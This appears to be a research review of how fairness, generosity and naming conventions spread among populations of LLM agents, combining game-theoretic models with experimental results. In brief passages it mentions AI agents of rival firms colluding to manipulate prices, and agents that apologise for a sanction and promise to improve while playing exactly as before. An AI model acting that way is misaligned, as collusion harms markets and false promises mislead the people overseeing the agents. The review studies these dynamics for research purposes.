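# How fairness and generosity norms spread through populations of interacting LLM agents

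## Norms, games and populations of agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to make its decisions. At each step, it sends the model a written description of the situation, called the prompt, and carries out the choice the model returns. Researchers now have groups of these agents play many rounds of games that economists and psychologists devised for people, such as splitting money, paying into a common pot or agreeing on a word. They want to know whether a way of behaving, particularly a fair or generous one, spreads until nearly the whole group follows it.

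Norms among agents matter in practice when the agents act for different owners. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that books tables at many restaurants and cancels most of them at the last minute. This benefits its user but harms the restaurants and other diners. Someone who owned every agent could forbid it, but separate owners each have a reason to let their own agent do it, so restraint has to come from outside rules or from norms among the agents. Cooperation can also be undesirable. Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents of rival firms could cooperate to manipulate prices.

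### What an agent reads and what it returns

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the experimenter decides what an agent knows about the game, its own past and the other players by putting it in the prompt. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a prompt with three parts. The first gives the rules, the points at stake and the aim of maximising one's own total. The second lists the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices, whether they matched and the running score. The third sets the format of the answer. The prompt does not tell the agent that it belongs to a population or how the program picks its partners.

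Studies of giving usually show agents more of the group. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave each agent its own history over five rounds and anonymised data on everyone's contributions and payoffs, and changed the labels every round so that agents could not track one another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, compared groups in which agents learn what each member gave with groups in which they learn only the average. The information agents receive limits what can spread, since an agent cannot copy or punish behaviour that its prompt leaves out.

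Experimenters also differ on whether to give agents a goal. Vallinder and Hughes tell their agents to finish with as many units as possible, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain the payoffs without suggesting an aim. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that a goal written into the prompt determines much of the outcome. Experiments with such a goal can show that agents sustain a norm when points are at stake, but not which norms would form among, say, purchasing agents whose owners tell them to "get a good deal" without defining a score.

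The model typically returns some reasoning followed by one move, such as a letter, a choice between two actions, or a number of tokens. Hu and colleagues also asked each agent to forecast what the others would contribute. The program then has to find the move in the text, and researchers must decide how to handle replies it can't read. In the prisoner's dilemma runs of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), a reply that is still unreadable after one retry counts as a refusal to cooperate, which would lower the measured cooperation of any model that often garbles its format. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's answers are. Hu and colleagues set it to zero for repeatable output, whereas Vallinder and Hughes set it to 0.8 so that agents running on the same model would produce different strategies.

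Every move requires a call to a model, which keeps most populations small. Ashery and colleagues worked mainly with 24 agents, and with 200 at most, in up to 40 runs, each a complete game from a fresh start. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on fixed networks in which each has three neighbours. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Bin Tareaf ran several games side by side on twelve models.

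Simulating much larger populations requires a shortcut, such as the one Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. With two names to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent's memory can take at most 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. Researchers can therefore query the model once for each possible memory, record its probability of picking each name, and let simulated agents draw from those probabilities without calling the model again.

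| Study | Game | Agents | Length of a run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* | Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 10 rounds | 30 per condition |
| Bin Tareaf | Public goods | 4 | 10 rounds | 30 per model at baseline |
| Hu and colleagues | Public goods | 10 | 10 rounds, then one more as a test | 3 per condition |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Donor game | 12 | 12 rounds in each of 10 generations | 5 per model |
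| Bin Tareaf | Naming game | 24 | Up to 3,000 pairings | 30 per model at baseline |
| Passaro and colleagues | Naming game | 1,000 to 100,000, simulated | Up to 100,000 rounds | 300 to 1,000 per condition |

With only three or five runs, one unusual run can move the average a good deal.

### The games

In the naming game, a program pairs two agents and each picks a name from the same list, often ten letters of the alphabet. In Ashery and colleagues' version, both agents gain 100 points if they pick the same name, whichever name it is, and both lose 50 if they pick different ones.

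The prisoner's dilemma also has two players, each of whom cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. Bin Tareaf uses the standard payoffs, in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by defecting (5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, 1 rather than 0 against a defector), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Any game with this conflict between individual and collective interests is a social dilemma.

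Repetition softens the conflict, because a player can respond to a partner's defection by defecting in a later round. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), groups of two or three agents are told that another round with the same opponents will follow with a probability of, for example, 99%, which gives 100 rounds on average. A known last round weakens the incentive to cooperate, because nobody can retaliate after it. A calculating player therefore defects in that round, then sees no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

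The public-goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Take ten agents with 10 tokens each, and a pot that triples whatever goes in before the program divides it equally among all ten. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 100 to 300 and each agent ends with 30. If one agent withholds, the pot grows from 90 to 270 and pays 27 to everyone; the nine contributors end with 27 and the withholder, who still has the original 10, ends with 37. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. In general an agent with endowment *e* and contribution *cᵢ*, in a group of *N* with multiplier *r*, receives

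*πᵢ* = *e* − *cᵢ* + (*r*/*N*) × (sum of all contributions).

Each token contributed returns only *r*/*N* to its giver, here 0.3, though it produces 3 for the group. The dilemma exists whenever *r* is between 1 and *N*. A free-rider is an agent that benefits from the others' contributions while giving little or nothing. Hu and colleagues use the same numbers for the first round but let winnings accumulate, so full contribution would triple everyone's holdings every round.

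In the donor game, one agent can help another by giving up less than the other gains. Vallinder and Hughes start each agent with 10 units and double every gift. A donor that gives up 4 is left with 6, and a recipient that also had 10 now has 18. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return a gift to its donor. Generosity can benefit the donor only through indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. This requires some record of reputation, so the donor reads what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

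In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of, say, 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder interested only in points would accept an offer of 20, so refusing it means giving up 20 points to deprive the proposer of 80. In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other cannot refuse. A large offer in the ultimatum game may therefore be only an attempt to avoid refusal, a motive that is absent in the dictator game.

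### Conventions, and norms that cost something

Americans drive on the right, but driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes how David Lewis built his account of such conventions on David Hume's. Hume's example is two men rowing a boat, who must keep time with each other to move at all and do so without any promise. A convention like this sustains itself because anyone who abandons it alone does worse. If every agent in a population says Q, for example, an agent that says M loses 50 points instead of gaining 100.

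A norm of generosity lacks that support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), conforming to a social norm is "almost never in the immediate interest of the individual". In the public-goods game, an agent that withholds its 10 tokens gains 7 whether the other nine give everything or nothing. The group gets richer as more agents contribute, but contributing doesn't become any more profitable for the individual agent.

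Results about naming conventions may not hold for giving, because the incentives differ. Agents earn more by switching to the name most others use, so a name's lead tends to grow. But an agent that isn't contributing has just as much reason to hold back after most of the population contributes as it did before. We therefore can't assume that if a certain share of stubborn agents can overturn an established name, the same share of unconditional givers can get a group of free-riders to contribute.

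The distinction between social dilemmas and coordination games is less sharp than this arithmetic suggests. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argues that a social norm turns a social dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose each player expects the others to cooperate and believes that they expect the same in return, and perhaps that they will punish anyone who doesn't. Mutual cooperation, rather than exploiting a cooperator, then looks like the best outcome. Cooperating together and defecting together both become stable, much like two rival names. But this depends on each player expecting enough others to comply, and a player who loses that expectation goes back to the original game and plays selfishly. Conditional cooperators, who contribute while others do and stop when they stop, fit this description.

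Fairness in the ultimatum game falls between the two cases. If responders refuse anything under 40, a self-interested proposer does best by offering 40. But responders must give up points by rejecting low offers to maintain the norm.

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) uses "norm" and "convention" interchangeably in its mathematical models, while noting that punishment often backs norms. Anagnou and Salge count a regularity as a norm if a group's members maintain it by affecting something each member acts as if it cares about, and if similar groups could have settled on a different one. A shared name in the naming game meets both conditions. Defining norms this broadly suits a search for norms of any kind, but it groups agreement on a letter with giving that lowers the giver's payoff, and only the giving has to persist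 when agents can gain by stopping.

### How behaviour spreads

The simplest way for a norm to spread is imitation, in which an agent reads in its prompt what others did and does the same. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) simulates sixteen participants at four tables of four, who play a public-goods game for five periods and change tables so that no two meet again. Between periods, each participant sees the contributions at the table it just left. If a generous table leads someone to give more at the next one, generosity reaches people who never met the original givers. Plain copying, a revised belief about what most people do, or a wish to pass a kindness on could each produce this chain, and the rise in giving would look the same in each case.

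Agents need a way to exchange messages to persuade each other, and many designs leave this out. *You Only Align Once* (2026) places a seed agent trained towards cooperation among unmodified agents that can read what it writes. Its counterpart, a seed trained on arguments for defection, tests whether messaging favours cooperation or spreads whichever behaviour the seed argues for.

Enforcement changes the payoffs. Agents can refuse unfair offers, withhold help from ungenerous agents, or spend resources to punish them. In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, members of a group with sanctions can spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give it 1. Each of the seven agents holds 20 tokens and the multiplier is 1.6, so an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute.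 Yet each of the six does better to keep its token and let the others punish. This second-order dilemma is hard to solve because a rule that members must punish those who fail to punish also has to be enforced.

Selection does not require any agent to change its behaviour. A rule keeps the agents or strategies that scored best and drops the others, as when users abandon an assistant that serves them badly. Vallinder and Hughes apply such a rule over successive generations of the donor game. New agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies, so the experiment combines selection with imitation. Selection favours high scores, whether or not they come from generosity. In the public-goods example, it would keep the withholder with 37 tokens and discard the contributors with 27, unless the contributors had some way to lower the withholder's score.

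Agents can also end up behaving alike when no norm has spread among them. Anagnou and Salge borrow an example from research on animals: in a dry landscape, every animal drinks at the same pool without having a norm of doing so. Agents running on the same model may likewise share a preference from their training. To help tell these cases apart, an experimenter can remove the agents' means of affecting one another and see whether the pattern disappears, and can repeat the run to see whether the group ever settles on something else.

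### Changed behaviour and lasting attitudes

An agent that gives more among generous partners may only be responding to its situation. Sociologists say that people have internalised a norm when it has become a motive of their own, so that they follow it even when unobserved and without fear of sanctions. For LLM agents, the practical question is whether the behaviour lasts after the conditions that produced it are gone.

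Hu and colleagues test whether agents stay generous after leaving generous company. For ten rounds, some groups include one or two programs that always contribute everything. In the eleventh round, each agent plays a single game with "9 new strangers", without those programs or any record of past contributions. The agent keeps only a summary of its beliefs that it wrote earlier. An agent that had merely adapted to a generous group should contribute less in this round.

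They also split each contribution into three parts that add up to it: what the others actually gave on average, the agent's error in predicting that average, and the gap between its prediction and its own gift. Suppose the others give 60% of their holdings, and an agent expects 50% and gives 40%. Its contribution is the others' 60%, minus 10 points for underestimating them and 10 points for giving less than it expected them to give. An agent's giving can therefore rise along with the group's while its willingness to match what it expects from others stays the same or falls.

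The model's weights do not change during such a game, so anything the agent "learned" can affect the eleventh round only through the text it carries along. The test therefore measures how far a written summary sustains generosity, which is narrower than internalisation in a person. Training a seed agent, by contrast, changes the model itself. In either case the evidence has to come from the agent's moves, because, as Anagnou and Salge warn, an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to do better, and then play exactly as before.

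## What mathematical models predict

Biologists, economists and physicists used equations to model how behaviour spreads long before anyone could build populations of LLM agents. The agents in these equations are very simple, as each follows one strategy at a time and switches to another by a fixed rule. This makes the predictions exact but also heavily dependent on the switching rule, especially on whether agents copy whoever earns most or the behaviour they see most often.

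### Copying what pays

The replicator equation describes copying by payoff. As Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) explain in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, a strategy's growth rate is proportional to how far its payoff lies above the population's average. If a share *xᵢ* of the agents use strategy *i* and earn *πᵢ*, while the whole population averages *π̄*, then

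d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* (*πᵢ* − *π̄*).

With only two strategies this becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*π*₁ − *π*₂), where *x* is the share using strategy 1. The equation assumes that the population is so large that chance evens out, and that it is well mixed, so any agent can meet any other. It applies whether successful agents leave more offspring, other agents imitate them, or an experimenter keeps the top scorers. Some researchers use payoffs from LLM play in it. The equation can't introduce new strategies, because a strategy that no agent uses stays at zero.

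In the naming game with two names, agents gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. If a share *x* of the agents say M, an agent saying M averages 150*x* − 50 points and an agent saying Q averages 100 − 150*x*. M therefore spreads if more than half the population says it and declines if less than half does. In the ten-agent public-goods game, contributing always leaves an agent 7 tokens worse off, so the share of contributors falls from any starting point, even 99%. Adding a few agents that always contribute doesn't reduce this disadvantage, because their tokens benefit contributors and withholders equally. Most of the theory of cooperation concerns ways to remove the disadvantage.

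### Why low offers win the ultimatum game

A simplified ultimatum game shows the same pressure at work on fairness. Proposers offer either half of the sum or a tenth of it. Receivers are either strict, refusing anything under half, or lenient, accepting both offers. The proposer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Strict receiver | Lenient receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
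| Proposer offers 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |

If a share *y* of receivers are strict, a fair offer earns 0.5 and a low offer earns 0.9(1 − *y*) on average. The low offer earns more as long as *y* is below 4/9, or about 44%. Enough strict receivers could keep offers fair, but they earn less than lenient receivers whenever somebody makes a low offer, so their share shrinks. Once it drops below 44%, low offers spread too. When every proposer is fair, strict and lenient receivers earn the same, so the strict share can still fall by chance. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, accordingly find that low offers with lenient receivers are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few players with other strategies cannot spread, while fair offers with strict receivers are not.

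People play the ultimatum game differently. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, one comprehensive review found a mean offer of 40% of the total, and responders in Western industrialised societies refuse offers under 20% about half the time.

Theorists have found several changes to the game that allow fairness to evolve. If proposers know what a receiver has refused before, refusing a low offer can lead to better offers later. A receiver who turns down 0.1 loses that amount, but a later proposer who hears of it may offer 0.5 instead of 0.1. With one later game, the expected gain exceeds the loss if the chance of this is better than one in four. Local interaction can also help, since receivers who reject low offers seldom lose anything if they mostly meet fair proposers. In small populations, random copying can make a group fair even when payoffs favour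 unfairness. Mandal and colleagues started their simulations with everyone unfair and found less fairness as they increased the size of the two groups towards 100 players each, because chance had less influence.

Repeated play can make fairness harder to sustain. Mandal and colleagues let the same proposer and receiver meet again with probability *δ* after each round, and both choose at the same time, reacting to the other's last move. One kind of receiver first demands half, then demands whatever the proposer last offered. A proposer who always makes a low offer, *l*, gets nothing from this receiver in the first round and 1 − *l* in every later one, for an average of *δ*(1 − *l*) per round. A proposer who starts with a fair offer, *h*, and then meets the receiver's demands gets 1 − *h* every round. Fairness therefore resists low offers only if *δ* is below (1 − *h*)/(1 − *l*). For offers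 of 0.5 and 0.05, this threshold is about 0.53, which corresponds to an average game length of roughly two rounds. Longer games favor low offers because the receiver gives in after one refusal and the proposer has more rounds in which to profit.

A receiver who always demands half removes this limit, at least against a pairing of low proposers with lenient receivers. But low proposers can still invade when receivers who give in appear along with them. The receivers' stubbornness protects fairness here, and repetition does little without it.

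### AI players that insist on fairness

In February 2026 Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, asked what happens if a designer adds players whose stubbornness never wears off. Their model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who play the two-offer game above, plus some number of AI players on either side. No people took part. The "humans" are imitators: a player earning *π*_A looks at another in the same role, human or AI, earning *π*_B, and copies it with probability

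1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*π*_B − *π*_A))).

The selection strength *β* sets how much payoffs influence whom players copy. A player copies someone earning 0.4 more about 51% of the time at *β* = 0.1 and almost always at *β* = 100. Players also rarely switch strategies at random. The outcome is the share of time the population spends, over the very long run, in each state where everyone uses the same strategy.

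There are three kinds of AI player: players that always offer half, receivers that always refuse low offers, and "discriminatory" proposers. The discriminatory proposers predict what a receiver will accept, without error in this model, and offer half only to receivers that would refuse a low offer.

| AI players added | Weak selection (*β* = 0.1) | Strong selection (*β* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-fair proposers | One makes human proposers fair, receivers only partly | Ineffective |
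| Strict receivers | One makes both human groups fair | About 58 needed |
| Discriminatory proposers | One makes full fairness more likely | About 8 needed |

Under weak selection, a single AI player has a large effect because humans can copy it but it never copies them. Under strong selection, payoffs determine which strategies spread. An always-fair proposer gives strict and lenient receivers the same 0.5, so receivers gain nothing by being strict. A strict receiver makes low offers less profitable. A discriminatory proposer rewards strictness directly, which the original game did not do. Song and colleagues also find that the two unconditional types, strict receivers and always-fair proposers, can substitute for each other at *β* = 100, where a total of 58 is enough, for example 20 strict receivers and 38 fair proposers. This substitution must have a limit, since fair proposers alone fail.

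These critical masses, the smallest numbers that overturn the unfair state, are below the numbers at which payoffs start to favour fair offers or strictness. With 58 strict AI receivers and 100 lenient human ones, a low offer earns 0.57 on average and a fair one 0.5. Fair offers earn more only above 80 AI receivers. Likewise, if all the human proposers offer low, strict receivers earn more than lenient ones only with more than 25 discriminatory proposers, well above the critical mass of 8. Below these payoff thresholds, the population can escape unfairness only if players repeatedly copy strategies that earn less. At *β* = 100 and 58 AI receivers, a low proposer who looks at a fair one copies it about once in 1,000 times. The long-run percentages don't show how long an escape would take, and a population of LLM agents that plays a dozen rounds may never escape.

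The discriminatory proposers are also more sensitive to the size of the offers. Over a wide range of offers, selection strengths and numbers of AI players, the population was almost always fair in about 50% of combinations with discriminatory proposers, compared with 88% with unconditional AI players. The comparison somewhat favors the unconditional players, because their range included up to 100 AI players on each side, while the discriminatory proposers were the only AI players in their populations.

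### Reputation

Image scoring is the classic model of generosity when recipients cannot refuse an offer. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), a donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Each player's score starts at zero, rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. A player's strategy is the minimum score a recipient must have to get their help. In one simulation with 100 players, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, each player took part in only 2.5 encounters per generation on average. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone with a score of zero or more.

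To find out when this works, Nowak and Sigmund simplified the score to whether a player helped the last time it could. Players either never help or "discriminate", helping those with a good score and those they know nothing about. If a player knows a given other's score with probability *q*, discriminators can hold out against players who never help only if

*q* × *b* > *c*.

Helping has an immediate cost *c*, and it brings a later benefit *b* only if the next donor knows about it, which happens with probability *q*. Cooperation therefore requires *bq* > *c*. It also requires that a generation last more than (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*) rounds on average, and that discriminators, who help only recipients with a good reputation, start above a minimum share of the population.

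The minimum share of discriminators can be high. In the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes, gifts double in value, so *b*/*c* is 2 and *q* must exceed one half. Their agents see what the recipient last gave, which makes *q* close to 1, and play 12 rounds, well above the 3 that the formula then requires. But with full information and a chance *w* of another round, Nowak and Sigmund's payoffs favour discriminators only when their share exceeds *c*(2 − *w*)/(*bw*). For an average of 12 rounds, that threshold is 59%. A population of LLM agents in which half reward generosity and half give nothing should, on this theory, move towards giving nothing. The comparison is rough because Vallinder and Hughes's agents can give any amount, whereas the model's players either help or don't.

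Reputation gives generosity a tipping point, which it doesn't have under plain selection. It also leaves a free-rider problem, because excessive generosity undermines the norm. Once everybody helps, players who help indiscriminately earn as much as those who check reputation scores, and can multiply by chance. When there are enough of them, players who never help can exploit them. Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations kept repeating this cycle, and cooperation lasted much longer when they excluded unconditional helpers.

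Checking reputations may also cost something. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (2016) considers donors who all use a shared list of reputations but don't all pay for its upkeep. In its basic model, donors who evade the fee help the same people and receive the same help as those who pay, so they earn more and eventually replace them, however small the fee. This is the same second-order dilemma that arises with punishment, except that the fee pays for information rather than sanctions.

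Image scoring also penalises justified refusals. A discriminator who turns away a miser loses score and may then be refused help. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an alternative, Robert Sugden's "standing" rule, under which a donor loses good standing only by refusing someone in good standing. The difference matters when players sometimes fail to give help they intended. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists showed that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation under such errors, and a systematic search found eight rules, the "leading eight", that can. Rules of this kind require donors to know whether a recipient has refused help and whom it refused. Vallinder and Hughes's prompts partly supply this information by tracing the chain of partners.

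Larger groups make reputation harder to sustain. With an average of about ten onlookers per encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in Nowak and Sigmund's groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The same number of onlookers is a smaller fraction of a larger group, so *q*, the probability that a player knows another's reputation, falls.

### Fewer neighbours

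Generosity can also survive without any reputation if agents interact only with their neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, consider agents on a fixed network who either help all their neighbours, at a cost *c* for each, or help nobody. Selection favours helping if

*b*/*c* > *k*,

where *k* is the average number of neighbours. "Favours" has an exact meaning here: a single helper placed at random in a population of *N* agents eventually takes over with a probability greater than 1/*N*, which is what pure chance would give it. That is a long way from predicting that most runs end in cooperation.

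The rule holds because helpers cluster. At each step a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring, with better-off neighbours more likely to succeed. Because offspring settle next to their parents, a helper competing for the place has on average one more helper among its other neighbours than a competing non-helper has. The helper therefore receives an extra *b*, but loses *ck* by helping all *k* of its neighbours. If *b* exceeds *ck*, it is better off than the non-helper and more likely to fill the place.

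The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than *k* and that selection is weak, meaning that the game has only a small effect on who reproduces. The result also depends on how agents update their strategies. If an agent instead keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to their success, the requirement rises to *b*/*c* > *k* + 2. If agents compete across the whole population to reproduce and then replace a random neighbour, selection never favours helping. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 500 agents, with a million runs for each setting, and found that *b*/*c* > *k* was necessary but not always enough.

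LLM agents that read about their neighbours and revise their play are closest to the imitation case. If each agent has three neighbours, generosity should spread only when a gift is worth more than five times its cost, and gifts in the donor game are worth only twice their cost. This threshold should not be taken too literally, because the model assumes weak selection and a population much larger than the number of neighbours. An instruction to maximise points probably makes selection strong, and a group of 16 is not much larger than 3. The more useful prediction is that generosity is easier when agents have fewer neighbours.

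### Copying what is common

All the models so far assume that agents know what others earn and copy the successful. Human behaviour only partly supports this assumption. Zheng and colleagues cite one experiment in which imitation accounts for about 62% of people's strategic choices, and others in which people respond to what others do rather than to what they earn. Agents can instead learn from their own payoffs by trial and error. In public-goods simulations on a grid, this sustained contributions at a lower multiplier than copying required. Agents can also follow the majority, as they do in most models of conventions.

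*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) gave the classical account of how a small group can overturn a convention. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion it holds. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents keep only that one. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its own. Everyone begins with B except a committed minority, a share *p* of the agents, which always hold A.

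In a very large population where any two agents can meet, the outcome changes abruptly at *p* ≈ 9.8%. Just below this critical mass, about 65% of all agents still hold only B, while just above it A takes over completely. Finite populations always end up with A, but the time this takes grows exponentially with population size below the threshold and only logarithmically above it. An old convention can therefore look permanent for a very long time and then vanish quickly. Ye and Zino give footbinding in China as a historical example. It outlived government efforts to abolish it that began in 1665, then disappeared within about 30 years from the 1910s.

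A simpler rule makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose each uncommitted agent adopts whatever most of its last five partners did. Let *s* be the share of all agents showing the new behaviour, including the committed share *p*. If partners are random draws from a large population, the chance that at least three of five show it is

*P*(*s*) = 10*s*³(1 − *s*)² + 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵,

and the share in the next round is

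*s*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*) *P*(*s*).

At the start, only the committed agents show the new behaviour, so *s* = *p*. With 10% committed, *P* starts at 0.9%, and the share rises from 10% to 10.8% and then stops at 11.0%. With 25% committed, *P* starts at 10.4%, and the share rises from 25% to 33%, 40%, 49%, 61%, 78%, 94% and 99.9%.

| Committed share | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | Stalls at 11% |
| 16% | Stalls at 23% |
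| 17% | Passes half in round 28, then takes over |
| 25% | Passes half in round 4, then takes over |

The threshold is about 16.5%. Just above it, a run that will eventually tip can look stuck. At 17% committed, for example, the share takes ten rounds to rise from 20% to 28%. An experimenter who stops early would overestimate the threshold.

The 16.5% threshold depends on how much agents remember. If they go by their last three partners instead of five, the same calculation gives 11.1%, and with ever longer memories the threshold approaches 50%, since a large sample rarely has a different majority from the whole population. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that the committed group could be about ten times smaller if its members communicated more than others did, while divisions between communities made the old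 consensus harder to overturn. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) used a majority rule much like the one above, but on grids and small-world networks through which the committed agents could move. Given enough time, the minority won in most set-ups, so the study came to focus on how long this took. It gives 20–30% as the usual range of estimates for the critical mass from theory and experiments with people. A critical mass measured among LLM agents likewise reflects how those agents use their memory as much as it reflects the power of minorities.

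Predictions about giving depend mainly on whether agents follow the majority at all. Xie and colleagues state that their model suits opinions that people lose little by changing, or that they change without calculation. If LLM agents give because most of their partners gave, the tipping-point model applies to generosity too, and committed givers making up 25% of the population could convert the rest. If agents compare payoffs, the public-goods model applies and the committed givers support free-riders. Conditional cooperators who give slightly less than the average they observe would fall between these cases, with giving declining a little each round.

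### What the equations leave out

These majority models treat the competing behaviours symmetrically, but a language model may have a preference from training. Even a mild preference can change the threshold substantially. In the five-partner example, if uncommitted agents choose the new behaviour 10% of the time regardless of what they have seen, the threshold falls from 16.5% to about 7%. If they choose the old behaviour 10% of the time instead, it rises to about 18%. A minority of the same size can therefore succeed with one name and fail with another, and a population may be generous from the start without agents copying one another.

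The agents in the mathematical models can't talk. They spread a behaviour by showing it or by earning more with it, whereas an LLM agent can explain why others should contribute, promise to contribute itself, or lie about what it gave. One persuasive message could have as much influence as many committed agents. The equations also leave out reasoning about the game. An agent that reasons can work out that defecting in the last round is safe, or refuse a low offer because it foresees the effect on its reputation, without having seen anyone do either. In the equations, new behaviour begins with one or two players, but LLM agents that run on the same model and receive similar prompts may well reach the same conclusion in the same round.

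## Convention experiments where every agent can meet every other

Of the experiments with LLM agents, the naming game comes closest to the mathematical models. In both, a program draws pairs at random from the whole population, and each agent learns about the group only through its last few partners. Ashery and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) ran the game on four LLMs: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the agents in a population ran on the same LLM.

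The prompt describes 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2". An agent's history therefore looks like the record of a single partner, although the entries come from whichever agents it met. The model must pick for Player 1 as an outside observer, and it gives the pick before the reason, so its written reasoning can't affect the choice. The program also shuffles the list of names every time, in case the model favours the first one.

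Ashery and colleagues tested the models' understanding by asking them about the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, though Llama 2 often miscounted how many times it had played a name. Agents also sometimes treated the partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to hurt the partner's score, which makes little sense when both players always receive the same payoff.

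### How a population comes to agree

Two agents picking at random from ten names match about once in ten tries, so most early pairings fail. Several names stay about equally popular for a while, and then one of them takes over. Populations reached agreement on all four models, by round 15 on three of them and later on Llama 2. A round includes more pairings in a larger population. With Llama 3, populations of 200 needed about as many rounds as populations of 24, and agents also agreed when the list contained the whole alphabet.

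Agents mostly keep a name that has just matched and switch to their partner's name after a mismatch. With two names to choose from and one pairing in memory, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. But this rule alone can't produce agreement, because if one agent says Q, the other says M and both switch, each name has as many users as before.

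Agreement must therefore come from the way agents respond to longer histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that says M in its first pairing and meets a partner that says Q switches to Q 99.5% of the time. If it has already matched on M once, it switches only 84% of the time. Agents using the more common name have matched more often, so a tendency like this helps that name spread.

### A shared preference that single agents lack

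If agents have no favourite, each name should win equally often over many runs. Sometimes they plainly have one. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly open with A, and their populations settle on A. The choice between Q and M is more puzzling, because single agents with an empty memory pick each letter about half the time:

| Model | Single agents whose first choice is M | Runs that M won, out of 40 |
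|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and call M the strong convention and Q the weak one. The evidence is overwhelming for the Llama models but thin for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the pair of names. In Llama 3 populations, X beat Y in all 40 runs, while F beat J in only 24.

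To find where the bias comes from, Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 chooses after each possible start to the game. The first choice is neutral, and the second is neutral or leans slightly towards Q, with 48.7% of choices going to M. The asymmetry appears at the third choice, once agents have two pairings in memory. The table compares each history with the same history with M and Q swapped. A model that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns.

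| First two pairings | Response that favours M | Response that favours Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, with a switch in between | Copies a partner who just said M: 85% | Copies a partner who just said Q: 45% |
| A match, then a mismatch | Leaves Q for M: 94% | Leaves M for Q: 84% |
| A mismatch, then a match | Repeats M: 100% | Repeats Q: 99.6% |
| Two matches | Repeats M: 99.9% | Repeats Q: 98.9% |

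Averaged over these eight histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time. About four-fifths of this bias toward M comes from the top row, where agents have failed twice and have little information to guide their choice.

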